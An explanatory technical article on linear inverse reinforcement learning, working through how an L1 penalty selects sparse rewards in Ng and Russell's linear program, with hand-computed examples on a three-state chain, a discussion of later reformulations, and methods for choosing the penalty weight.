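# L1 Penalties and Sparse Feature Selection in Linear Inverse Reinforcement Learning

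## The problem: many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each situation the agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In the inverse problem, an observer watches an agent that already behaves well and tries to work out which reward it could be maximising.

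Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which rewards make a given behaviour optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Choosing is the hard part because many rewards fit any given behaviour, including the reward that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell call this difficulty degeneracy.

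An observer can copy behaviour without inferring the reward behind it, but knowing the reward helps when conditions change and when predicting new behaviour. A list of what to do in each situation tends to fail when the surroundings change even slightly, whereas the goals behind it usually still apply. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits this argument to Russell. In a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Someone who knows what a taxi driver cares about can also guess the driver's route through a part of town where nobody has watched that driver. The survey lists taxi routes and pedestrian movements among the things researchers have tried to predict this way.

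### A three-state chain

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves among a set of states by choosing actions. For each action a, the entry in row i and column j of the transition matrix P_a is the probability that taking a in state i leads to state j. A policy picks an action for each state. The agent receives the reward R(s) whenever it is in state s, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from state s onward.

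A small example shows most of the problem. Three states, numbered 1, 2 and 3, stand in a row. The actions left and right move the agent one place, except that going left from state 1 or right from state 3 leaves it in place. The discount factor is 0.5. The expert, the agent whose behaviour the observer sees and assumes is optimal or nearly so, always goes right.

The observer knows all of this and lacks only the reward vector R = (R1, R2, R3). Suppose R = (0, 0, 1). Starting from state 1, the expert passes through state 2 to state 3 and stays there. It collects discounted rewards of 0, 0, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total value of 0.5.

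### From behaviour to inequalities

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation in a few lines. The value of the expert's policy in any state equals the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the expert lands next. With one entry per state, that is

V = R + γ P_expert V.

Here P_expert is the transition matrix under the expert's policy. Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP_expert)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and so

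V = (I − γP_expert)⁻¹R.

The inverse always exists when γ is below 1. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand it as the sum I + γP_expert + γ²P_expert² + …. Row i of P_expert^t gives the probabilities of being in each state t steps after starting from state i. The entry in row i and column j of the sum is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an expert who starts in state i, where a visit after t steps counts as γ^t. For the chain, this matrix is small enough to fill in by hand.

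| Starting state | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 | Visits to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ), the total discounted time for any agent. Multiplying the table by R gives the values V(1) = R1 + 0.5R2 + 0.5R3, V(2) = R2 + R3, and V(3) = 2R3.

A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays. In each state, taking some other action a once and then going back to the expert's policy must do no better than following the expert throughout. The reward in the current state is the same either way, so only the value of the next state matters, and the condition is P_expert V ≥ P_a V in every row. Substituting the formula for V gives the optimality constraints:

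(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a.

Ng and Russell proved that a reward makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if it satisfies all the inequalities. The inequalities are linear in R, so we can apply linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear objective under linear constraints.

In the chain the only alternative is to go left. From state 2, going right leads to state 3, whose row in the table is (0, 0, 2), and going left leads to state 1, whose row is (1, 0.5, 0.5). The difference, (−1, −0.5, 1.5), supplies the coefficients for state 2. The other two states work the same way:

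- State 1: −R1 + 0.5R2 + 0.5R3 ≥ 0
- State 2: −R1 − 0.5R2 + 1.5R3 ≥ 0
- State 3: −R2 + R3 ≥ 0

The middle line is the sum of the other two, so it adds no further constraint. The expert's behaviour shows only that state 3 is at least as good as state 2, and that state 1 is no better than the average of states 2 and 3.

### The cone of solutions

These conditions do not narrow down the reward much. The zero reward satisfies them, since it makes every left-hand side 0. So does every constant reward, such as (5, 5, 5), because the coefficients in each line add up to zero. This is true beyond this chain, because all rows of a visit table have the same total, so the difference between any two rows sums to zero. Under a constant reward, no action is better than any other, so whatever the expert does is optimal.

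If R passes, so does any positive multiple of it, because multiplying an inequality by a positive number leaves it true. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves more generally that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding the same constant in every state does not change the optimal policies in any environment. The sum of two passing rewards also passes. A set closed under addition and multiplication by positive numbers is a convex cone, and *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the solutions form one in continuous spaces too.

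For the chain the whole cone fits in one formula. A reward makes "always right" optimal exactly when it has the form

R = c(1, 1, 1) + a(−1, 0, 0) + b(0, −1, 1),

where c is any number and a and b are zero or positive. The boundaries of the two constraints that matter happen to meet at a right angle, so the cone takes up exactly a quarter of the space. An observer who drew a reward vector in a random direction, without looking at the expert at all, would have one chance in four of drawing a reward that fits.

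Recent work calls this collection the feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cone, then restricts it to non-negative rewards that sum to 1. This removes the zero reward and the freedom to rescale. The constant reward remains, and the paper gives it as an example of a degenerate solution that a solver may return.

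The cone can also be much thinner than in the chain. If an agent with two states can stay or switch, and always stays, then each state must be at least as good as the other, so only constant rewards fit. Komanduru and Honorio's classification includes a case in which no nonzero reward makes the expert optimal. As worded, that case cannot arise when rewards depend only on the state, because a nonzero constant always fits. It is more useful to ask whether any non-constant reward fits.

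Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh compare rescaling a reward to counting in cents instead of dollars, and they file it, together with constant rewards, under "representational" unidentifiability. What they call "experimental" unidentifiability does more damage: two rewards express really different goals, and the observed behaviour happens to be optimal under both. The chain has plenty of these. Here are three rewards that fit:

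- (0, 0, 1): the agent wants to be in state 3.
- (−1, 0, 0): the agent wants to avoid state 1 and is indifferent between the other two.
- (1, 0, 3): the agent likes state 1, and likes state 3 enough to leave it.

Suppose a wall now separates states 2 and 3, so that going right from state 2 leaves the agent in place, and the agent starts in state 2. Under the first reward, the agent's choice of action makes no difference. Under the second, the agent presses right and stays put. Under the third, it goes left and settles in state 1. All three rewards perfectly explain the behaviour on the old chain, but they disagree when used for prediction or reuse, which are the reasons for wanting a reward.

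More data of the same kind would not help, since the observer of the chain already knows what the expert does in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell made this point in 1998. Assuming a noisier expert, one who picks better actions more often but not always, does not help by itself either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes the problem as ill-posed under two standard models of that kind. Amin and Singh propose watching the same agent in several environments, which in the chain would mean building the wall and seeing what the expert does. An observer who cannot do that needs some further preference to choose among the rewards that fit.

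### Rewards built from features

Giving each state its own unknown number becomes unwieldy when there are many states, and it leaves the observer with nothing to say about a state that is new. The common alternative is to describe states by features, meaning measured properties such as a car's speed or its distance from the car ahead, and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w1φ1(s) + w2φ2(s) + … + wkφk(s).

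The functions φ are known, but the weights w are not. Abbeel and Ng use this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as driving, where a person can name the considerations but finds it hard to specify how to trade them off. A separate reward for each state is the special case in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

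A policy's value is also linear in the weights. It is the weighted sum of the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Suppose the chain has two features, position and an end marker. Position equals 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, and the end marker equals 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. From state 1, the expert's feature expectations are 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 for position and 0.5 for the end marker, so the value there is 3.5w1 + 0.5w2.

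The optimality constraints become the inequalities 1.5w1 + 0.5w2 ≥ 0, 2.5w1 + 1.5w2 ≥ 0 and w1 + w2 ≥ 0. There are now two unknowns instead of three, and no choice of weights gives a constant reward other than zero. But the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 3) and (0, 0) all satisfy these inequalities. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also notes that, for linear rewards in general, the trivial all-zero reward still explains the behaviour.

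### Why an L1 penalty gives exact zeros

One natural preference is for simple rewards, where few states or features matter. A vector is sparse if it has few nonzero entries. Among the rewards above, (0, 0, 1) has one nonzero entry and (1, 0, 3) has two.

Minimising that count directly is difficult because 30 features already give more than a billion subsets. The count is also not convex, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one nonzero entry but the point halfway between them has two. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is 1 for (0, 0, 1) and 4 for (1, 0, 3). It is convex, and linear programming can handle it. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) describes such replacements as turning intractable problems into solvable ones.

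An example with two variables shows why penalising total size can produce zeros. Suppose x and y must satisfy x + 2y = 2, which is a straight line, and we want the point on it with the smallest penalty. If the penalty is |x| + |y|, the points of equal penalty form a square standing on one corner, centred on the origin. As the square grows, it first touches the line at a corner, (0, 1), where x is exactly zero. If the penalty is x² + y² instead, the points of equal penalty form a circle, which has no corners, and the growing circle first touches the line at (0.4, 0.8), where neither variable is zero.

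In the picture, a unit of y contributes twice as much to the target as a unit of x. The L1 norm penalises both equally, so the solution with the smallest penalty uses only y. The squared penalty barely grows as x first moves away from zero, so its solution always includes a little x.

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, drew the same picture for regression, with ellipses in place of the line. When the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the L1 penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, while the squared penalty divides every coefficient by the same factor. For fitted coefficients of 3 and 0.4, an L1 penalty that subtracts 0.5 leaves 2.5 and exactly 0. A squared penalty that divides by 1.5 leaves 2 and about 0.27, and no finite squared penalty would bring the second coefficient to zero.

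The corners make zeros likely but don't guarantee them. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows a regression in which the contours meet the square along an edge, so both coefficients are nonzero. If the requirement is instead the straight line x + y = 1, it lies along a side of the square, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have the same L1 norm. Whether the answer is sparse or spread out then depends on the solver.

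## Writing the penalised linear program

An L1 penalty alone would select the zero reward, which satisfies the optimality constraints and has the smallest norm, so the objective also needs a term that favours nonzero rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used the margin, which is how much worse the best alternative action is than the expert's action. They looked for a reward that "maximally differentiates the observed policy from other, sub-optimal policies", and they penalised the size of that reward. In *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Cevher describes the two aims as finding a reward that is simple and robust.

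When the observer knows the expert's whole policy, the program is:

maximise Σᵢ minₐ [(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R]ᵢ − λ‖R‖₁

subject to (P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a,

and −Rmax ≤ Rᵢ ≤ Rmax for every state i.

The subscript i denotes the entry for state i, and the minimum runs over the actions that the expert does not take in that state. The observer supplies the penalty weight λ, which is the penalty per unit of absolute reward, and the reward bound Rmax, which is the largest absolute reward allowed in any state.

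### What each part does

The first term is the sum, over all states, of how far the best alternative action in each state falls short of the expert's action. Every state counts equally, including those the expert almost never reaches.

The optimality constraints are needed even when the program maximises the margins, because the sum of the margins can be high while one of them is negative. Suppose the expert can move to either X or Y from states A, B and C, and stays for good in whichever it reaches. It chooses X from A and B, and Y from C. The margins are V(X) − V(Y) in A and B and V(Y) − V(X) in C, so they add up to V(X) − V(Y). Without the constraints, the best solution would give X a positive reward and Y a negative one, and the expert's move from C would become a mistake.

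The constraints force X and Y to have the same value, so every margin is zero and the penalty drives the whole reward to zero. This result is disappointing but correctly shows that no reward of this kind gives the expert a reason for all three moves. Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is likely to return the zero reward for experts who pursue a series of conflicting subgoals.

The bound keeps the objective finite. Doubling R doubles both the margins and the penalty, so without a bound, any reward that scores above zero could be scaled up to score higher, and there would be no best solution. Zhu and colleagues point out that the value of Rmax does not affect which entries are nonzero, so the observer can choose any positive number. Choosing 100 instead of 1 only multiplies the solution by 100.

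### The program for the chain

In the three-state chain, each state has only one alternative action, so the minimum is over a single term. The rows of the table are the constraint coefficients from the previous section, and the last row is their sum.

| Where the agent deviates | Effect on visits to state 1 | Effect on visits to state 2 | Effect on visits to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
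| State 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| State 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum (c) | −2 | −1 | 3 |

Each entry compares two agents from the next step onward. One goes right, as the expert does, and the other goes left once and then follows the expert. Starting in state 1, the agent that goes right makes one fewer discounted visit to state 1 and half a visit more to each of states 2 and 3. The totals in the last row are the visit effects c = (−2, −1, 3). Raising R3 by one unit raises the summed margin by 3, while raising R1 by one unit lowers it by 2. A negative reward in state 1 therefore increases the margin, but by less than a positive reward of the same size in state 3.

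The objective for the chain is

−2R1 − R2 + 3R3 − λ(|R1| + |R2| + |R3|).

Set Rmax to 1. With no penalty, the best reward is (−1, −1, 1), which has a summed margin of 6. All three entries are at the bound because each one increases the margin, even though state 2 adds only 1. Now let λ be 2.5, so each unit of reward, positive or negative, subtracts 2.5 from the objective. A reward of 1 in state 3 adds 3 to the margin, for a net gain of 0.5. A reward of −1 adds only 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so both of those entries become 0. The best reward is now (0, 0, 1), with margins of 0.5, 1.5 and 1 in the three states and an objective of 0.5. Without the bound, (0, 0, 10) would score 5 and (0, 0, 1000) would score 500.

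The bound on the rewards can also make the solution sparser. Zhu and colleagues mention that an observer who knows the reward is never negative can require 0 ≤ Rᵢ ≤ Rmax. In the chain, that change gives (0, 0, 1) without a penalty, because rewards on states 1 and 2 were useful only if they were negative.

The program usually has a unique solution with few nonzero rewards, which is how Vroman (2014) describes it in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but there are exceptions. If λ is exactly 2 in the chain, giving state 1 a negative reward increases the penalty by as much as it improves the rest of the objective, so (0, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and every reward vector between them are all optimal.

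### Closest alternative or all alternatives

Published versions of the program differ in the margin term. The original uses only the smallest margin among the alternative actions in each state. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, sum the margins over all of those actions. They found that the sum worked better, and explain that the minimum may fail when the expert's policy is not the only optimal one. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, also uses the sum.

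The failure appears in the chain if the agent has a third action that does exactly what right does. The closest alternative to the expert's action is then always this duplicate, so every margin is zero whatever the reward. Only the penalty remains, and the program returns the zero reward for any positive λ. Summing over the alternatives avoids this, since the duplicate contributes nothing and going left contributes what it did before. However, an action that is disastrous everywhere can contribute most of the sum, in which case separating the expert's action from a close competitor adds little to the objective.

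Choi and Kim also measure margins from the moment the agent acts, so the next state's value is multiplied by γ once more. In the chain, this halves the visit effects to (−1, −0.5, 1.5), and a penalty weight of 2.5 would then give the zero reward instead of (0, 0, 1). Anyone copying a value of λ from other code should check which convention it uses.

### Making it linear

Linear programming does not accept minimums or absolute values directly, but both disappear with the help of extra variables. For each state, introduce a number tᵢ to stand for the smallest margin and a number uᵢ to stand for the absolute reward. The program becomes:

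maximise Σᵢ tᵢ − λ Σᵢ uᵢ

subject to

- tᵢ ≤ [(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R]ᵢ for every state i and alternative a
- 0 ≤ [(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R]ᵢ for every state i and alternative a
- −uᵢ ≤ Rᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every state i
- −Rmax ≤ Rᵢ ≤ Rmax for every state i.

The first line allows tᵢ to be no larger than any of the margins in state i. Because the objective increases with tᵢ, the solver raises tᵢ until it equals the smallest margin. Similarly, uᵢ must be at least as large as both Rᵢ and −Rᵢ, and the penalty weight λ makes the solver lower uᵢ to the larger of the two, which is |Rᵢ|. The same method would not work for maximising the largest margin or the absolute rewards, because it relies on the objective raising tᵢ and lowering uᵢ until they reach these bounds.

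With N states and k actions, the program has 3N variables and 2N(k − 1) + 4N inequalities. Alger's (2017) Python implementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, builds the matrices in this layout. Zhu and colleagues introduce variables only for the margins and leave the L1 norm in the objective for their software to convert, so they count 2Nk inequalities.

| Problem | States | Actions | Variables | Inequalities |
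|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state chain | 3 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 5×5 grid | 25 | 4 | 75 | 250 |
| 16×16 grid | 256 | 5 | 768 | 3,072 |

If tᵢ ≥ 0, the first line implies the second, so N simple bounds can replace N(k − 1) optimality constraints.

Each row of the matrix P_expert must come from the action the expert takes in that state. Derivations often relabel the actions so that the expert takes "action 1" everywhere, which is harmless as long as the matrix is still built this way. Alger's code instead computes the inverse for each state as if the agent took that state's expert action everywhere. The result is correct for the chain, because the expert always goes right. On a grid where the expert goes up in some squares and right in others, the inequalities no longer describe the expert's policy.

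### The 5×5 grid

Ng and Russell first tried the program on a grid of 25 squares. Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* describes an agent that starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right square, where it stays. The agent chooses among the four compass directions, but with a 30% chance it moves in a random direction instead. Since the random direction is sometimes the chosen one, the intended move happens 77.5% of the time.

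The observer knows the policy and all the transition probabilities, and has to recover the reward. The Gradient notes that only one square has a reward, and shows that the recovered reward becomes simpler as λ rises. Shaz-5, who reimplemented the experiment, also recovered a reward close to the true one.

The grid is an easy test because the true reward has only one nonzero entry out of 25, and an L1 penalty favours sparse rewards. Success on it is little evidence that the method would work for an expert whose reward is slightly positive or negative on many squares.

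### Rewards built from features

When the state is continuous, such as the position and speed of a car, there are infinitely many optimality constraints, and a finite vector can't list the reward at every state. Ng and Russell's second program therefore writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights w. The expert's value is then linear in w, so the margins are too.

Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains the two other changes. The program checks the expert's action only in a large sample of states. It also gives up strict constraints, because the features may be too crude to express any useful reward that makes the expert optimal. In their place it applies a function p to each margin:

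p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0.

The program then maximises the sum, over the sampled states, of the smallest p(margin) in each state, subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1 for every weight. Because p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, a shortfall of 1 in one state cancels a margin of 2 in another. Choi and Kim note that the factor of 2 was a heuristic choice. The program stays linear because this minimum can again be written using an extra variable tᵢ.

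This program has no L1 term, so an observer who wants it to select features has to add one. The limits on the weights replace Rmax and prevent unbounded growth, but they do not favour zeros. In the chain with two features, position and end marker, the three margins from the previous section add up to 5w1 + 3w2. The best weights within the limits are (1, 1), although either feature alone would explain the behaviour. Subtracting an L1 penalty with λ = 4 would change the best weights to (1, 0), because a unit of weight adds 5 for position but only 3 for the end marker, and the penalty subtracts 4 from each.

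Ng and Russell tested this version on the mountain-car task, where a car has to reach the top of a hill. According to Shaz-5, the true reward is −1 for every step until the car arrives. The candidate reward depended only on the car's position, through 26 bell-shaped features, and the program recovered the overall structure of the true reward. Leaving out speed was a substantial hint, because it meant the observer had already decided that only position mattered. The program had no L1 term, so nothing in it selected among the 26 features.

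### Learning from sampled trajectories

Often the observer has only recordings of the expert, with no list of what it would do in every state. The third program compares the expert with whole policies instead of single deviations. It assumes that the observer can simulate any policy and can find the best policy for any given reward. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the expert's recorded trajectories, which gives an estimate of its feature expectations.
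2. Pick a random policy and estimate its feature expectations by simulation.
3. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise the sum of p(expert's value − other policy's value) over all the policies collected so far.
4. Find the best policy for the resulting reward, add it to the collection and return to step 3.

Choi and Kim's version stops when the expert outperforms the newest policy by at most a small tolerance under the latest reward. As they write it, the program in step 3 again bounds the weights and has no L1 term.

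On the chain, the expert's feature expectations from state 1 are 3.5 for position and 0.5 for the end marker. Suppose the first comparison policy always goes left. It stays in state 1, so its feature expectations are 2 and 0, and the expert's advantage is 1.5w1 + 0.5w2. The best weights are (1, 1), which give the reward (1, 2, 4). The best policy for that reward is to go right everywhere, which matches the expert, so the procedure stops after one comparison. The weights again include both features.

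Ng and Russell tried this version on a continuous grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise. The true reward was 1 in a corner region covering 4% of the square and 0 elsewhere. According to Shaz-5, the algorithm produced reasonable solutions with bell-shaped features spread over two dimensions. Parr calls the algorithm an "important first step", but not very practical or efficient.

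### A 2025 reformulation

Zhu and colleagues returned to the first program, the one with a full policy and an L1 penalty. Most later inverse reinforcement learning methods lead to nonconvex problems, where a solver can settle on a solution that is best only among its neighbours, and a second run may give a different answer. This worries Zhu and colleagues because neuroscientists use inferred rewards to plan experiments and analyse animal behaviour. The penalised program is convex, so any solution a solver reaches is as good as the best one. They implemented it with a short piece of code in CVXPY, a Python package that accepts convex problems in nearly their mathematical form.

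Zhu and colleagues mainly tested the program on a 16×16 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay, with a 10% chance that its action is instead picked at random from the five. They gave the program the exact optimal policy and transition probabilities, set λ = 2 and Rmax = 100, and solved it in 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. They say other methods generally need minutes at a similar scale. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, and the optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of states.

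The 94% agreement with the expert's actions is less informative than it looks, because the optimality constraints already require the expert's action in every state to be at least as good as every alternative under the recovered reward. Any disagreement must come from ties, where another action is equally good, or from rounding in the solver. The zero reward satisfies the same constraints, and its agreement score would depend entirely on how the software breaks ties.

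The cosine similarity compares the rewards themselves. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores scale. Zhu and colleagues say that a random reward should score around 0, which is true if the random entries are positive as often as negative. Two lists of 256 random numbers between 0 and 1 would instead score about 0.75. The measure also changes when someone adds a constant to the reward, although that constant can never be inferred from behaviour. In the chain, (−1, −1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with (0, 0, 1), even though adding 1 to every entry of the first vector and halving the result gives exactly the second.

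One grid is enough to show that the program runs fast at this size and can recover a reward resembling the true one, but not how often it does so. That would require testing many grids and several true rewards, some with many nonzero entries. The same comparison with λ set to zero is also needed to tell how much of the 0.85 comes from the L1 penalty and how much from the margin term.

A second experiment does not assume that the observer knows the whole policy. A simulated snake chases a reward around a 48×48 grid, and each time it arrives, the reward jumps to a random square. No single fixed reward explains the whole path, so Zhu and colleagues cut the recording at each jump and solved a separate program for each piece, using only the states that the snake visited in it. The snake took 2,022 actions, and the reward moved 48 times. With λ = 0.5, the square with the highest estimated reward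 was the reward's true location in every piece, and the total computing time was 0.43 seconds.

The snake example shows that the program can work with partial data, but it is an easy case for recovering a reward. The observer was told when each reward moved, which happened when the snake reached it. Choosing the last square of each piece as the reward's location should therefore work just as well, with no optimisation.

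## Choosing the penalty weight

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 2 on the 16×16 grid and to 0.5 for the snake. These values may not suit other problems, because the effect of λ depends on its size relative to the visit effects, which change with the environment and the discount factor. In the three-state chain with a discount factor of 0.5, the visit effects are (−2, −1, 3), and setting λ to 3.5 gives the zero reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visit effects would be (−2, −1.8, 3.8), and the same λ would give (0, 0, 1).

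### The zero threshold

The objective is M(R) − λ‖R‖₁, where M(R) is the summed margin of a reward R. Multiplying R by a positive constant multiplies the objective by the same constant. If the objective is positive for some reward, larger multiples of that reward are better until an entry reaches the bound Rmax or −Rmax. If it is negative, smaller multiples are better, and the best multiple is zero. Apart from ties, the program therefore returns either the zero reward or a reward with at least one entry at Rmax or −Rmax.

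A nonzero reward has a positive objective exactly when its summed margin divided by its L1 norm is greater than λ. The program therefore returns a nonzero reward if any feasible reward has a ratio above λ. The largest such ratio is the zero threshold:

λ0 = max M(R)/‖R‖₁, over all nonzero R that satisfy the optimality constraints.

Above λ0, the zero reward is the only solution, and below it every solution is nonzero. In the chain, each unit of reward adds at most 3 to the summed margin, so the ratio cannot exceed 3. The reward (0, 0, 1) reaches this bound, so λ0 is 3. The threshold does not depend on Rmax, because scaling a reward does not change the ratio.

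Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, calls this a phase transition and reports their claim that R is "bounded away from 0" when λ is below λ0. This follows from the scaling argument, in which the reward jumps straight from zero to the bound.

The L1 penalty favours the zero reward, and the margin term excludes it only while λ is below λ0. On the chain, the program returns (−1, −1, 1) even at λ = 0, so the penalty isn't needed to exclude the zero reward.

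### Which states keep a reward

When each state has only one alternative action, the summed margin is c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + …, where c_j is the visit effect of state j. The objective then splits into a separate piece for each state:

c_jR_j − λ|R_j|.

A positive reward in state j gains c_j − λ per unit, and a negative reward gains −c_j − λ per unit. If the optimality constraints did not interfere, the best choice would be:

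- R_j = Rmax if c_j > λ
- R_j = −Rmax if c_j < −λ
- R_j = 0 if |c_j| < λ.

If |c_j| equals λ, every value between zero and the bound with the same sign as c_j is equally good. The observer computes the reward from this closed form and checks whether it satisfies the optimality constraints. If it does, the reward also solves the full program, because adding constraints can never improve the optimum.

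All the rewards that the closed form gives for the chain pass this check. With Rmax = 1, the solutions are:

| Penalty weight | Best reward | L1 norm | Summed margin | Margin per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ λ < 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 < λ < 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 < λ < 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| λ > 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | – |

The penalty weight λ sets how much margin a unit of reward must add to be worth keeping, so raising λ makes the reward sparser but lowers the summed margin. Dropping the reward in state 2 lowers the summed margin by 1, dropping the reward in state 1 lowers it by another 2, and dropping the last reward removes the remaining 3.

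The summed margin is a poor measure of fit. All three nonzero rewards make the expert's action strictly best in every state, so they fit the behaviour equally well. The summed margin falls from 6 to 3 between (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), even though these rewards differ only by a constant and a change of scale and so express the same preferences. The reward in the middle row, by contrast, makes state 2 better than state 1, so raising λ from 0 to 2.5 introduces a preference between those states and then removes it.

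The penalty removes entries from the reward without shrinking the ones that remain. In the chain, the reward in state 3 is 1 for every λ from 0 up to 3, then drops to 0. Arora and Doshi describe the penalty as a form of regularisation that prefers rewards with smaller values, which can mislead someone who knows it from regression, where it shrinks each coefficient gradually.

The program does not estimate how large the rewards are. An expert whose true reward is (0, 0.5, 1) also always goes right, so the program would receive the same input and return the same answer. The 1 in state 3 is just the value of Rmax. Larger problems can produce intermediate values when an optimality constraint holds an entry below the bound or when two alternative actions become equally good. Even then, the value comes from the constraints and does not measure how strongly the expert cares about that state.

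### A formula for the threshold, and where it overshoots

Computing λ0 from its definition means searching over all feasible rewards. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a critical penalty weight:

λmax = inf ‖z‖∞, over all z in ∂J(0).

Here J is the negated summed margin, ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of z, and ∂J(0) is the subdifferential of J at the zero reward, meaning the set of slopes J has there. With one alternative action per state, J is linear with a single slope, −c, so the formula gives the largest absolute visit effect. With several alternatives, each way of choosing or mixing them gives its own list of visit effects, and the formula uses the list whose largest absolute entry is smallest.

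For the chain this gives 3, which is correct, but in general the formula gives only an upper limit on λ0. The zero reward satisfies the constraints, and the proof tests whether moving away from it in any direction would improve the objective. Some of those directions lead to rewards that violate the optimality constraints, so the program could never return them. The formula therefore gives the largest ratio of margin to L1 norm over all rewards, whether or not they explain the expert's behaviour. The program returns the zero reward for any penalty weight above λmax, but it may also do so for some weights below λmax.

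A small change to the chain produces a gap. Suppose the observer suspects that state 2 matters and penalises its reward at a quarter of the usual rate, so the penalty is λ(|R1| + 0.25|R2| + |R3|). If the reward in state 2 is measured in units four times as large, this becomes an ordinary L1 penalty with visit effects (−2, −4, 3). The formula then gives a critical value of 4.

The reward that reaches a ratio of 4 is (0, −1, 0), but it does not explain the behaviour. An agent in state 1 would rather stay there than pass through state 2, so the margin in state 1 is −0.5. To satisfy the constraint, the observer must add either a positive reward in state 3 or a negative reward in state 1. Adding 1 in state 3 gives (0, −1, 1), with a summed margin of 4 and a penalised size of 1.25, for a ratio of 3.2. Adding −0.5 in state 1 gives a ratio of about 2.7. The true threshold is therefore 3.2, and for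 any λ between 3.2 and 4 the program returns zero even though λ is below the formula's threshold.

When λ is just below 3.2, the solution is (0, −1, 1), which gives margins of 0, 2 and 2 in the three states. The summed margin is high, but in state 1 going left is as good as going right, so an agent trained on this reward could stay in state 1 forever. An observer who tunes λ should look at the margin in each state as well as the total.

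The gap can also appear when the penalty treats all states equally, as in the earlier example where the expert chooses X over Y from two states and Y over X from a third. With a discount factor of 0.5, the summed margin is 2R_X − 2R_Y, so the formula gives a threshold of 2. But the constraints make every margin zero, so the true threshold is 0.

### Searching for the threshold by bisection

Ng and Russell's advice, as Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents it, is to choose λ just below λ0, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend finding that value by bisection, which means repeatedly halving an interval that contains the threshold:

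1. Choose a lower limit at which the program returns a nonzero reward and an upper limit at which it returns zero.
2. Solve the program with λ halfway between them.
3. If the result is zero, make this λ the new upper limit. Otherwise make it the new lower limit.
4. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough, and keep the last nonzero reward.

On the chain, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 10. It tries 5 and gets zero, then tries 2.5 and gets (0, 0, 1). The next values are 3.75 and 3.125, which both give zero, and 2.8125, which gives (0, 0, 1) again. Ten solutions narrow the interval to less than 0.01.

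Bisection avoids the gap in the formula because it solves the full program, including the constraints, at every step. The formula can still set the upper limit. Choosing any one alternative action in each state, adding up the visit effects as in the chain, and taking the largest absolute entry gives a rougher limit with less work. No reward can have a higher ratio than this limit, because the smallest margin in a state is never larger than the margin over the chosen alternative.

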